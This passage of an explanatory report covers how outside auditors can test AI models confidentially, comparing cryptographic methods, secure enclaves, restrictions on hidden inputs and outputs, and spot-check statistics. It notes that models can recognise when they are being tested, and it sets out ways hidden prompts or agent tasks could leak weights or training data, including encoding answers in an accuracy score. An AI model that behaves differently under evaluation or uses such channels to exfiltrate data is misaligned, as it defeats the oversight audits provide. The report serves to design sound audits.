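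*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, by South and colleagues, demonstrated this in 2024 on a range of small models. Their software converts a model into a circuit and generates two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The developer then makes a proof for each test item. Publishing the proofs as a simple bundle reveals every response, but the developer can instead use an additional circuit to combine them and reveal only the accuracy figure. After the audit, a customer who doubts a response from the finished product can ask for a proof that it came from the same weights.

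In the running example, the auditor would know that the committed model had earned its score, but the developer would have all 1,000 prompts. Whoever makes the proof normally has to run the model, which requires both the weights and the prompts in readable form. *NanoZK* (2026), which proposes a separate proof for each layer of a language model, also lists both among the data the prover holds. The auditor can't make the proof instead, because it would then need the weights. Even the private benchmarks that South and colleagues propose are hidden only from the public, since the company that runs its model on them can see them.

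The prompts can therefore be used only once. The auditor has to wait for the developer to commit to its weights before sending the prompts, and has to write new ones for the next model. Reusing them would be risky, especially with large models. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which leaked test data inflated scores more for larger models.

### What the three methods cost

Homomorphic encryption has become much faster. In 2020, Segal and colleagues wrote that it could perform at most a few hundred basic logic operations per second. Several groups can now run Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does so with software that automatically decides how to divide the work between GPUs. Memory is also an obstacle, because Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that the same model would need 112 terabytes without compression. They cut large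 models' memory requirements by a factor of more than 100.

For MPC, *FuseFSS* (2026) gives recent timings for BERT-large, an older language model with about 340 million parameters that analyses text but does not write it. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that most tests of cryptographic methods stop at about the scale of BERT. The survey's main figure for a larger model comes from PUMA, a 2023 system in which three parties share the computation and must follow the protocol. For zero-knowledge proofs, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the performance of zkLLM, a system built for language models.

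| Method | Model, task and setting | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt, one H100 GPU | 366.4 s | Fan and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt, one H100 | 94.5 s | You and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt, eight H100s | 25.3 s | You and colleagues |
| MPC | BERT-large, 128 tokens, one RTX PRO 6000 GPU for each of two parties | 3.0 s, plus 2.5 s of preparation | *FuseFSS* |
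| MPC | LLaMA-7B, each generated token, three parties | About 5 minutes | *From Models to Services* |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Llama-2-7B, one complete run | 388.3 s to prove, 2.4 s to check | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |

An unprotected H100 processes a 128-token prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model in a fraction of a second. The enclave's reported overhead of under 5% would add less than three minutes to a one-hour test. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks that put the overhead under 7%.

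Even so, homomorphic encryption may already be practical for a test as simple as the running example. If the prompts fit into 128 tokens and the answers are single letters, the system from You and colleagues would need about 26 hours on one H100. Eight GPUs could finish in a little over three hours if they split the prompts between them without slowing each other down. Auditors could save more time by encrypting only the secret part of a long prompt. Fan and colleagues cite a system that processed 4,096 tokens with Llama-2-7B in 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090 GPUs, with only the last 128 tokens encrypted.

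The timings for homomorphic encryption cover only the processing of the prompt. Longer responses would take far more time, because the model generates them one token at a time. *Cachemir* (2026) addresses this by storing intermediate results for reuse, on models up to Llama-3-8B. The leading commercial models are also much larger than any in the table.

MPC also requires large amounts of data. *FuseFSS* uses about 37 gigabytes of key material for each run of BERT-large, so 1,000 prompts would require about 37 terabytes. The two parties exchange about 2.4 gigabytes per run.

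At zkLLM's speed, a developer making zero-knowledge proofs one after another would need four and a half days to cover 1,000 runs, and the auditor could check them all in about 40 minutes. This is still a large improvement on the general-purpose software from South and colleagues, which needed 2,781 seconds and a 219-gigabyte key for one proof on a model with 250,000 parameters. Proving time also seems to rise more slowly than model size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves facts about a model's training and not its audit score, increased the model size 104-fold, to 13 billion parameters, and its proving time rose only about eightfold, to 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens.

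*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a much faster alternative. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the auditor's check takes about 12. But each proof includes the weights along the path, so it reveals a small part of the developer's secret.

Developers would also have to disclose at least something about the model's architecture. Jayashankar and colleagues assume the architecture is public, Segal and colleagues expect MPC to hide the weights but not the network's structure, and South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs reveal the general type of model. An enclave can hide the inference code, as it partly did in the 2026 pilots.

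Small classifiers are a more realistic use for now. South and colleagues proved one prediction by a 3,600-parameter network in 0.3 seconds. They point to CV screening tools and internal police models as systems that outsiders cannot test through a public API.

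## How narrow the approved code has to be

Reading the audit code helps the developer only if the code determines what will happen to its model. It may not, because a program can also serve as another program's input. An *interpreter* is a program that reads a second program and carries it out. The software that runs Python scripts is an interpreter, and it treats each script as a text file. Suppose the auditor submits an interpreter as its audit code and keeps the script secret. The developer then reads this:

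```
script = [HIDDEN]

release run(script, model)
```

The developer can understand both lines of the approved code and check the hash in the attestation report, yet still not know what the hidden script does. It might score 1,000 answers, or it might copy out the weights. Beers and Toner report that in the 2024 trial, each side could approve or deny every computation. That right gives the developer little protection if the approved code can run any script.

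A developer who approves the code approves every computation it could perform on the inputs it accepts, which we call the *approved class*. In the running example, the class contains one test for every possible set of 1,000 prompts and answers, and each test releases a single accuracy figure. With the interpreter, the class contains every program, so the approval rules nothing out.

A reviewer might also overlook some interpreters. NVIDIA's Data Designer software accepts templates written in Jinja, a small language for inserting variables into text such as prompts. *Security*, a page of the software's documentation, warns that when one user submits a template and someone else's system runs it, the template becomes part of the "remote code execution surface", the places where an outsider might get their own code to run. NVIDIA advises operators of shared systems to treat such templates as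 "untrusted user programs". A hidden file of prompt templates could therefore contain programs, even if the audit code labels it as text.

### From a fixed loop to an AI auditor

Most audit code falls between the running example and a full interpreter. The running example is about as narrow as a useful audit can be, since the developer controls everything except the questions and the answers that count as correct.

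The code becomes slightly broader if the auditor also hides its sampling settings. These include the temperature, which sets how random the model's choice of each token is, the maximum length of a response and the number of attempts at each prompt. An auditor has good reasons to vary them. For example, a single attempt could miss a dangerous ability that appears once in a hundred tries. The developer still controls what the code does with each response, but no longer knows whether the settings resemble those in its product or how many responses there will be, and without an upper limit 1,000 prompts could produce a million responses.

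Some auditors want to examine the model's internal workings as well as its responses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes *black-box* access, which allows an auditor only to send inputs and analyse outputs, from *white-box* access, which covers the weights, the architecture and all the *activations* (the numbers that a model computes at each layer between prompt and response). It describes access to internals as highly limited at present. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. According to Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, models can recognise that they are being tested, sometimes without any sign of it in their written reasoning, and evaluators need access to the internals to counter this.

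One way to provide this access is a menu of approved operations. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes an add-on for vLLM, a program that runs language models. One of its operations records the activations at chosen layers. Another, called *steering*, adds a list of numbers (a vector) to the activations while the model is responding, which pushes its behaviour in a particular direction. Each request can set its own layers, vector and strength. A developer that approves steering therefore agrees to a type of intervention without knowing its direction. Even seeing the vector might not help much, since a reviewer would find it hard to tell what it does from the numbers.

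McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a menu designed by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. Besides recording and steering, the menu lets an auditor see which of the model's specialised parts handle each token and measure how small changes to the input affect the output. Pour Demain tested software for recording activations inside enclaves, using eight GPUs and GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave slowed the model by about a third, compared with 5–7% in ordinary use. Most of the extra delay came from a setting the recording software requires, which increases the encrypted traffic between the processor and the GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work with the company that supplied the enclaves, so they have an interest in the result, but they report an overhead several times the usual figure.

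These tests show that the hardware can support such a menu, but not whether the menu protects the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard set of operations that would expose useful signals from inside a model without exposing its parameters. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the operations as a design that still has to be built and tested.

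A menu can also be so flexible that it amounts to an interpreter. NNsight is a system for experiments on the internals of large models. In one example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a researcher sets three of a model's internal values to 10, and the model completes "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight converts each experiment into a data file and sends it to a server to run. The file can combine 217 basic operations, and researchers can use them to change the model's weights or even train it further. This flexibility is harmless on the server described in the paper, because it hosts models whose weights anyone can download. If a developer approved the same server software for a secret model and let the auditor hide the experiment file, it would be approving almost any computation on the model's weights.

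An *agent harness*, software that lets a model work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser, is broader in a different way. The hidden inputs are the task descriptions and any accompanying files. A task can include instructions to write and run a program, so hidden text can lead to almost any program running on the machine. The developer still controls which tools the model has, which files and networks those tools can reach, how many steps the model can take and what the harness releases at the end. Above all, a reviewer would need to check that the tools cannot reach the weights, since a task could include instructions to copy them.

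In the broadest arrangement, the approved code runs a second AI model as the auditor. This model reads secret written instructions, questions the developer's model for as long as it needs to, and returns a verdict. The instructions are in ordinary English, but they act as a program that the AI auditor interprets. With one set of instructions, the auditor might test whether the model helps people build weapons, and with another, whether the developer trained the model on a particular set of documents. The code and the form of the verdict, pass or fail, would be the same in both cases, so the code no longer shows what the audit measures. The developer can still insist on a particular AI auditor, identified by its hash, and limit the length of the conversation and the form of the verdict.

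### What hidden inputs can draw out of a model

The developer's main concern is that an auditor could use hidden inputs to learn the company's secrets while claiming to run a test. Weight theft is the most obvious danger, but Das (2026), in *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation*, a technical draft for discussion among internet engineers, treats extraction as a broader problem that includes a trusted user given too much authority. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, even the size of the weights or of the code that runs the model can be highly sensitive.

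Training data is at risk even in the running example. To find out whether the developer trained its model on certain books, the auditor could fill the 1,000 prompts with passages from them, each cut off just before a hard-to-guess word, and put the missing words in the answer key. A high score would suggest that the model had memorised the books, which would interest a publisher preparing a lawsuit. The developer would have approved exactly the same code as for a biology test.

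An auditor can also use the single accuracy figure to find out whether the model answered each of several prompts correctly. Suppose the auditor enters one prompt once, another twice, another four times, and so on, doubling each time until the ninth prompt appears 256 times. These take up 511 of the 1,000 places, and the auditor fills the other 489 with prompts marked against an answer that the model will never produce. If the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, the score shows which of the nine it got right. For example, a score of 0.261 means 261 correct answers, which is 256 + 4 + 1, so the model got only the first, third and ninth prompts right.

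The number of correct answers has 1,001 possible values, from 0 to 1,000, so the auditor learns just under 10 bits per run at most (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 128 billion bits, so copying it at that rate would take about 13 billion runs. In an audit this narrow, the developer has little reason to worry about leaking the full weights, and should worry more about leaking a few well-chosen facts.

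The risk grows if the audit releases whole responses to the auditor alone, as in the 2026 pilots, because the auditor could ask the model to recite passages from its training data. This adds less risk if the model is already on sale, since every customer can try the same thing through the API. But a developer can watch its API for suspicious patterns and cut off a customer, which it can't do in an audit with hidden prompts. The audit adds more risk if it covers an unreleased model or a version without its usual safeguards.

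Developers may also face risks that nobody has described yet. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, studied the risks of giving outside evaluators access to commercial models and matched types of access with types of risk. It acknowledges that its list is not exhaustive and that publicly identified risks may differ from potential ones.

### Approved functions with free arguments

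DataSHIELD, an open-source project that began in 2009, lets medical researchers analyse patient records without seeing them. Hospitals and research institutes keep the records on their own servers, and an outside analyst sends commands to those servers and gets summary statistics back. The data's owner approves the functions available to the analyst, but the analyst chooses the *arguments*, the values that go into each function. The owner is like an AI developer that approves the audit code and lets the auditor choose the inputs, with patient records in place of the model.

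*DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the controls on those arguments. The server rejects any command not on the approved list. It also rejects text containing forbidden characters and, by default, text longer than 80 characters, or 20 in some cases. No function displays individual records. The server won't return a table in which a group contains only one or two patients, and it won't fit a statistical model with too many unknowns for the number of patients.

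Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, showed that an analyst could get around these controls using only basic functions, such as those that calculate a mean or a covariance, which measures how far two lists of numbers rise and fall together. DataSHIELD checked that the lists were long and varied enough, but it let the analyst supply one of them. Each covariance between a hidden list and a list the analyst already knows gives one equation about the hidden values. With enough different equations, the analyst can solve for every value.

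Huth and colleagues tried this on invented records and recovered the body mass index of all 250 patients to within about two trillionths. Every command complied with DataSHIELD's rules, and each result was harmless by itself. The time needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of patients, so the method would also work on larger datasets. Huth and colleagues conclude that any series of queries could be dangerous if it combines hidden data with enough known values, and that such a series may be hard to spot when it is spread over several functions.

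The same reasoning applies to a menu of operations on a model's internals. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying activations by weights and adding the results. If an auditor can set the activations to any values it likes and read the results exactly, each result gives it an equation about the weights. A reviewer who approved the operations one by one could miss this, just as DataSHIELD's checks missed the covariances.

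Huth and colleagues also considered systems, including PySyft, in which users write their own functions and the data owner reviews them. In such a system, an analyst would have to write the known values into the code, where a careful reviewer might notice them. An audit with hidden inputs removes that chance, because the values would arrive in a file that the reviewer never sees.

After Huth and colleagues contacted DataSHIELD's developers, the two groups together identified the functions that created the risk, and the developers planned to block them by default. Avraam and colleagues describe the resulting setting, whose default value, "banana", blocks eight functions that an analyst could use to create or send in lists with known contents. Analysts can no longer choose arguments freely, but they can still get the means and covariances that researchers need.

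The default setting still allows other functions that Avraam and colleagues associate with a different known attack, in which the analyst compares two groups that differ by a single patient. A hospital can block these functions too with a stricter setting. The default probably allows them because so much medical research depends on selecting groups of patients.

DataSHIELD also keeps a permanent log of every command, which only the data's owner can read. According to Avraam and colleagues, a multi-step attack tends to leave a recognisable pattern in the log, while a single-step attack looks like ordinary analysis. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* acknowledges that the system depends mainly on organisational safeguards and offers no formal guarantee against the worst case. According to the paper, there is no known malicious multi-step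 attack, and the owner could trace a serious breach to a user and withdraw that user's access.

Logs would be less useful to an AI developer. An attack shows up as a pattern in the arguments, which the developer's copy of the log has to omit when the audit's inputs are hidden. Someone else, or a program running in the enclave, would have to look for the pattern.

### Restricting what goes in

The simplest protection is to give each hidden input a type and a range. The approved code could stop unless the temperature is between 0 and 1, the number of attempts at each prompt is between one and ten, and the layer number is on an agreed list. This deals with most of the risk from hidden sampling settings. It helps much less with prompts, because almost any request can be written as a short text. A length limit makes it harder to hide a long program in a prompt but doesn't prevent a short question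 about the training data.

Steering vectors need a stricter rule because they are the kind of known numbers that made the DataSHIELD attack possible. Huth and colleagues recommend that a function should create and use such numbers in one step, so that the analyst never has a known list to combine with other functions. Approved audit code could similarly calculate the steering vector inside the enclave from two hidden prompts, because in the method that *vLLM Hook v1* demonstrates, the vector is the difference between a model's activations with and without a particular instruction. The auditor would then never supply or see the vector, but it also could not use vectors that it had worked out elsewhere.

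PySyft's `ExactMatch` input policy ties approved code to one named file, which stops the auditor from later using an approved biology test to ask about the training data. The policy doesn't help if the approved file already contained questions about the training data.

The developer could learn more about the file's contents by writing a program that checks the hidden prompts inside the enclave before the model reads them and returns only "accept" or "reject". The auditor would approve this program too. A simple version could reject repeated prompts, which would block the doubling method described above unless the auditor reworded each copy slightly. A more complex version could compare the prompts with the developer's training data and reject any that contain long passages from it. The training data would also stay secret because it would never leave the enclave.

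A language model could also check the prompts against an agreed description of the audit. This would help most with agent tasks and instructions for an AI auditor, which simple rules can't assess. But the model would make mistakes, and an auditor with its own copy could test prompts until it found some that the model wrongly accepted. The developer would also learn something about the prompts from each rejection, so the two sides would need to limit the number of tries. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe no check of this kind in the 2026 pilots.

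### Restricting what comes out

Limits on the output are more dependable because they hold no matter what the hidden inputs contain. An AI auditor that returns one pass-or-fail verdict reveals at most one bit, even if its secret instructions are malicious. A developer can therefore accept very broad code if the output is restricted enough. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* relies partly on this principle. It proposes sending everything that leaves the enclave through a controlled channel designed to limit how much an evaluator can extract.

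A weakness of counting bits is that some bits matter far more than others. A single "yes" could confirm that the developer trained its model on stolen books. The total also grows with every run, so a limit on each run needs to be paired with a limit on the total. An auditor that learns 10 bits from one audit could learn 1,000 from a hundred, and several auditors could pool their results. Das lists this kind of accumulation among the problems that protections against extraction have to address.

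PySyft can enforce part of this. OpenMined shows data owners how to write an output policy that counts runs and blocks any beyond an agreed number. Its example allows ten runs, but the function returns its entire input, so if a data owner approved it for real data, the first run would reveal the whole input. The example is only meant to demonstrate the counter, but it also shows why OpenMined still expects people to review the code. PySyft does not include stronger policies, such as a limit on the total information released, so users would have to write their own.

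Another option is to add random noise to the result. This makes a simple audit only slightly less precise. With 1,000 prompts and an accuracy of about 50%, chance produces a typical error of 1.6 percentage points, and noise with a typical size of one point would raise that to about 1.9. The noise would hide any answer that the auditor had encoded in only a few prompts, because each prompt changes the score by a tenth of a point. An answer repeated 256 times would still be visible.

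An auditor that can run the same test many times can also average out the noise. Huth and colleagues showed that their attack on DataSHIELD still worked with noisy results if they could repeat it often enough. *Differential privacy* addresses this by adding a measured amount of noise and setting a budget for how much all the results together can reveal about any one person in the data. It stopped the attack in their tests, but a single covariance used up the entire budget even with a lot of noise, leaving nothing for ordinary research.

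An audit that releases one figure once would use much less of such a budget than an analyst who needs dozens of statistics. It is less clear what the budget would protect, because differential privacy is designed to hide one person's record among many, and a model's weights do not divide into records in the same way.

### Hiding part of the code

All of these restrictions depend on software to enforce them, because approving a program does not confine it once it is running. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, warns that PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved code without proper isolation, so an attacker whose code was approved could take over the whole server.

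The redaction method from Trask, Messing and colleagues relies less on people reading the code. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code calls only functions on an agreed list, or *allowlist*. The researchers reason that a secret program is made up of smaller functions, which are made up of still smaller ones, until the pieces are too basic to contain secrets. A developer's inference code may be valuable, but it consists largely of calls to public libraries such as PyTorch, and nobody needs to hide that a model adds two lists of numbers. If no function on the allowlist can send data out of the enclave, the hidden code can't either. The other side receives the redacted code and the enclave's confirmation that the hidden parts passed the check.

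An auditor could use this to hide its scoring method in the running example:

```
for i = 1 to 1000:
    response = model(prompts[i])
    score = score + [REDACTED: add, multiply, compare]

release score / 1000
```

The case for allowing this is that an auditor's methods can be as sensitive as its questions, because a developer that knows them may be able to game the audit. A private auditor may also have spent years developing a way to grade responses. The developer would benefit too, because it would otherwise have to show the auditor its inference code or ask the auditor to trust code that nobody outside the company had checked. An automatic check would also save reviewers time and would not become less thorough over thousands of lines of code.

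An allowlist of harmless functions does not limit what they can compute together. The homomorphic encryption systems described earlier run an entire language model using only addition, multiplication and shifting numbers along a list. An allowlist with those three entries would therefore permit a program as complicated as the model. DataSHIELD had the same problem on a smaller scale, since its means and covariances were all on the approved list.

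The allowlist protects the auditor better than the developer. The auditor worries mainly that the developer's hidden inference code will send its prompts out of the enclave. Banning functions that use the network directly addresses this, provided that the responses go only to the auditor. The developer worries about what the auditor will learn from the result, which both sides have agreed to release. In the example above, if the hidden expression could read the weights, it could encode some of them as a number and add that to the score. The released figure would look like any other result. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that the auditor's list should also exclude functions that leak intellectual property, but addition and multiplication leak it only when combined in particular ways.

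The developer could make the redaction safer by restricting the hidden code's inputs and outputs. The visible code could give the hidden code only the response and the correct answer, with no access to the weights, and require it to return 0 or 1. The auditor could still hide how it marks each response, but the final figure would again have only 1,001 possible values. This works well for scoring but is much harder to apply to a hidden method that needs the model's activations, because those depend closely on the weights.

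Existing models may not fit the scheme without extra work. Replacing the proprietary functions in Gemini's inference code was too large a task for the 2026 pilots, and those functions could not go on an allowlist because outsiders had no way to confirm what they did.

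## Why hidden inputs deter cheating even when the procedure is known

An auditor can redact part of its scoring method, but the developer can still read the rest of the code and may work out the redacted part over several audits. A careful auditor therefore plans for a developer that knows the whole procedure. Similarly, cipher designers have long planned for opponents who know how the cipher works.

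### The inputs as the key

A cipher consists of a method for scrambling messages and a *key*, a secret value that determines how the method scrambles them. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the system should cause no trouble if an enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public.

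In an audit with open code, the method is public and the audit inputs serve as the secret key. The auditor in the running example relies only on keeping its questions secret from the developer.

Hiding the method as well would make cheating harder. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies Kerckhoffs's principle to AI, accepts that an attacker who doesn't know how a system works first has to find out. The usual objection is that secrecy also keeps away people who would report flaws. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model this objection mathematically. Hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. Some report what they find, while others exploit it, usually for more money. A closed system takes more effort to search, which deters the hackers who report flaws more than those who exploit them. With enough hackers, exploiters are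 therefore more likely to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one.

The model is deliberately simple, and Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical study of the question. The model also supports publishing audit code more than showing it only to the developer. A developer that finds a flaw in the scoring has little reason to report it if the flaw raises its score. Outsiders have a reason to report it, but they can't examine code that only the auditor and the developer have read.

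Audit prompts also work less well as a secret key than a random number does. Petitcolas draws a general lesson from Kerckhoffs's rules, that secrets should be few and easy to replace. A computer can generate a new cipher key at once, while experts may need weeks to write new prompts. Someone who learns a quarter of a long key still can't read the message, but a developer that obtains a quarter of the prompts can prepare its model for them.

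### The chance of catching a fault

Suppose an auditor draws prompts at random from a large pool, all of which the approved code accepts, and the model fails on a share *p* of the pool. The chance that the model handles one prompt correctly is 1 − *p*. The chance that it handles *n* separately drawn prompts correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that the auditor sees at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

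If the model fails on 1% of the pool and the auditor draws 300 prompts at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 95%. If the developer obtains some of those prompts in advance and trains the model to pass them, only the rest can expose a failure, so that chance falls.

| Prompts the developer has fixed in advance | Prompts that can still expose a failure | Chance of at least one failure |
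|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 95% |
| 75 | 225 | 90% |
| 150 | 150 | 78% |
| 225 | 75 | 53% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% |

The first row stays the same even if the developer knows the formula, the pool's subject and the number of prompts. The developer would have to reduce the failure rate across the whole pool from 1% to about 0.23% to have even a 50% chance of a clean result. If it does this by making the model better at the task, the audit has served its purpose. It may also find a way to suppress failures only on this kind of test, which the formula can't distinguish from real improvement.

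A small leak does more damage when the audit has a pass mark. Suppose the model in the running example would answer 60% of the questions correctly and needs 70% to pass. If the developer has 250 of the 1,000 prompts and trains the model to answer them all, the model gets those 250 right and about 450 of the other 750, for a total of about 700, which is the pass mark.

The formula assumes that prompts are drawn at random. Auditors often write prompts by hand around topics they have thought of, and 300 variations on 30 themes may work more like 30 draws, which have only a 26% chance of catching a 1% failure rate. If the auditor doesn't sample the whole pool evenly, the formula also requires failures to occur throughout it, because questions in English won't catch a model that fails only in Malay.

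The scoring also has to be correct. If the scorer detects only half of the failures, the chance of catching one falls to 78%, the same as if half the prompts had leaked. A scorer that wrongly marks 1% of good responses as failures would report at least one failure in 95% of audits of a perfect model.

A case from Japan shows what can happen when a company learns the inputs. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, and it realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library to test how well it dealt with scams. According to internal documents described by the trade magazine Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent advertisements. They repeatedly searched for these terms and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. This removed some real scams, but it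 also made the results that Meta believed regulators were viewing look cleaner. The test method, typing words into a public search box, was never secret, but Meta needed the particular words to know which advertisements to delete.

### Hiding which answers count

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses the Japanese case to motivate an audit in which the company knows every possible question but not which ones will count. The model being audited makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor compares the rate of yes decisions for two groups of people, and the company fails if the gap exceeds a limit. Because the company runs the model, it can change the answers it sends to the auditor without changing the model. With 400 cases split equally between the groups, it can hide one percentage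 point of the gap by changing two answers.

In their protocol, the two sides first agree on a larger set of cases, for example 2,000. The company answers them all and commits to the answers. The auditor then picks 400 at random and fetches the answers through *private information retrieval*, a form of encryption that lets someone look up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. Each lookup takes about 28 milliseconds in a 128-megabyte database. The auditor still sees only 400 answers, so the company reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit.

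To detect changed answers, the auditor includes a few check cases for which it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps from the company's public service. If the company has changed *m* of *N* answers, and each of *k* check cases has a probability *q* of looking like any other case, the chance of catching a change is:

1 − (1 − *qm*/*N*)ᵏ

The spot-check formula applies here, with *qm*/*N* as the failure rate. With five check cases and *q* = 0.8, the chance of noticing two changed answers among 400 is only about 2%. When the draw is hidden, the company needs a safety margin, because a random 400 may show a wider gap than the full 2,000. By Godinot and colleagues' theorem, about 220 changed answers are enough for a 95% chance of passing, and the auditor would then have a 37% chance of catching the company.

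However, the theorem gives a sufficient number of changes, not the minimum. A company willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could change only about ten answers. That is the same share as two in 400, so the chance of detection would still be about 2%. The hidden draw forces the company to choose between a serious risk of failing and a serious risk of exposure, which is a weaker guarantee than one might infer from the jump from two changes to 220.

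Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to models trained on three real datasets, assuming a company that tries to hide half of its unfairness. The hidden draw often roughly doubled the chance of detection. On one text dataset, where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, that chance stayed very small even with 50 check cases.

The developer cannot change the answers inside an enclave, because the approved code receives them directly from the model. The protocol is more useful when the developer insists on running the model on its own machines.

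### The warhead inspector's choice

Arms-control researchers have designed an inspection in which the inspector's only secret is a choice between two options. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way for a country to prove that an object is a real nuclear warhead without revealing its design. They published a version in *Nature* in 2014, and Glaser and Goldston summarised that version in the slides *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015).

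Philippe, Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles in INMM's workshop proceedings *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014). Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. If each cup holds 30, she secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He would have counted 100 whatever number the cups held, so he learns only that they match.

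Suppose Alice is cheating and the cups hold 30 and 40. She can prepare buckets of 70 and 60, which will both reach 100 if Bob pairs them with the cups as she hopes. If he pairs them the other way, he finds 90 in one and 110 in the other. She knows the whole procedure, but she has to fill the buckets before Bob chooses the pairing.

In the real inspection, one cup is a warhead the inspector trusts, for example because the inspector's side picked it at random from a deployment site. The other is the object under inspection. A machine fires neutrons through each object onto an array of detectors, which are small vials where passing neutrons create visible bubbles. The pattern of bubbles would reveal the warhead's design, so the host country loads each detector beforehand with enough bubbles to bring the final count to an agreed total, such as 1,000. If the objects match, every detector ends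 close to 1,000, with only random variation.

*Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, a 2013 paper by the same three researchers, describes a test in which the host knows the equipment, the angles and the detector positions before it loads the detectors. The inspector chooses which detectors to use on which object only after the host has loaded them. A host with a fake could load one set to suit the genuine warhead and another to suit the fake, but the chance that the inspector will match each set to the intended object is only one in two. If the inspector repeats the test with newly loaded detectors, the chance of catching the host at least once in five rounds is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. The workshop paper and the slides give 50% for one round and round the five-round figure down to 95%.

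These figures assume that a wrong pairing always shows up. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, allow for measurement error and for inspections with several objects. With *n* objects, including the trusted one, and a probability *β* of missing a wrong pairing, the host's best chance of escaping in one round is:

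1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

The host does best if every object except the trusted one is a fake. It escapes detection if the inspector happens to give the trusted warhead the only detectors that suit it, which has a probability of 1/*n*, or if the measurement misses the mismatch, which has a probability of *β*. For ten objects and *β* = 0.1, the host escapes 19% of the time. With two objects and the same *β*, the inspector catches the host in 45% of single rounds, compared with 50% if measurements never missed a mismatch, and in about 95% of five-round inspections.

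Philippe and colleagues tested the method on blocks of aluminium and steel, using seven detectors and neutrons of one energy. They could confirm when objects matched and identify those that differed significantly. This supports the physics of the comparison, but the experiment didn't involve a real warhead or anyone trying to deceive an inspector.

The inspector's secret is much easier to protect than a file of prompts. The inspector can make the choice on the spot, after the host has sealed the detectors, so there is nothing to steal beforehand. Making a new choice for the next round takes no effort.

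### Freezing the model before disclosing the code

An AI audit can get some of the same benefit by putting its steps in the right order. If the auditor discloses its code while the developer is still training the model, the developer can tune the model to that kind of test. The safer sequence is:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor discloses the audit code.
3. The developer reviews and approves the code.
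4. The auditor draws the inputs, and the enclave runs the code on the committed model.

The developer learns about the test only after it can no longer change the model. The 2024 trial did not enforce this order, since both sides approved the code before submitting the model and the data. In a real audit run that way, a developer could read the code before deciding which version of its model to submit.

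If the auditor draws the inputs after the freeze, nobody can leak the selection beforehand, but the pool can still leak. Suppose the auditor draws 300 prompts from a pool of 10,000. A developer that has obtained the pool can train its model on all 10,000, which is a small amount of data for a language model. The pool therefore has to be too large to memorise, or the auditor has to write the prompts after the freeze. Segal and colleagues' fairness test with random image alterations follows the same logic.

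After the freeze, secrecy no longer affects the current score. Even if the auditor showed the developer all 1,000 prompts, the committed model's responses would not change. Secrecy then protects only later audits that reuse the prompts. An auditor that writes new prompts every time could publish the old ones so that outsiders could check their quality, but most auditors need to reuse good tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on audit inputs without the auditor's consent. It also suggests that auditors add marker text to their test sets so they can later check whether a model was trained on them.

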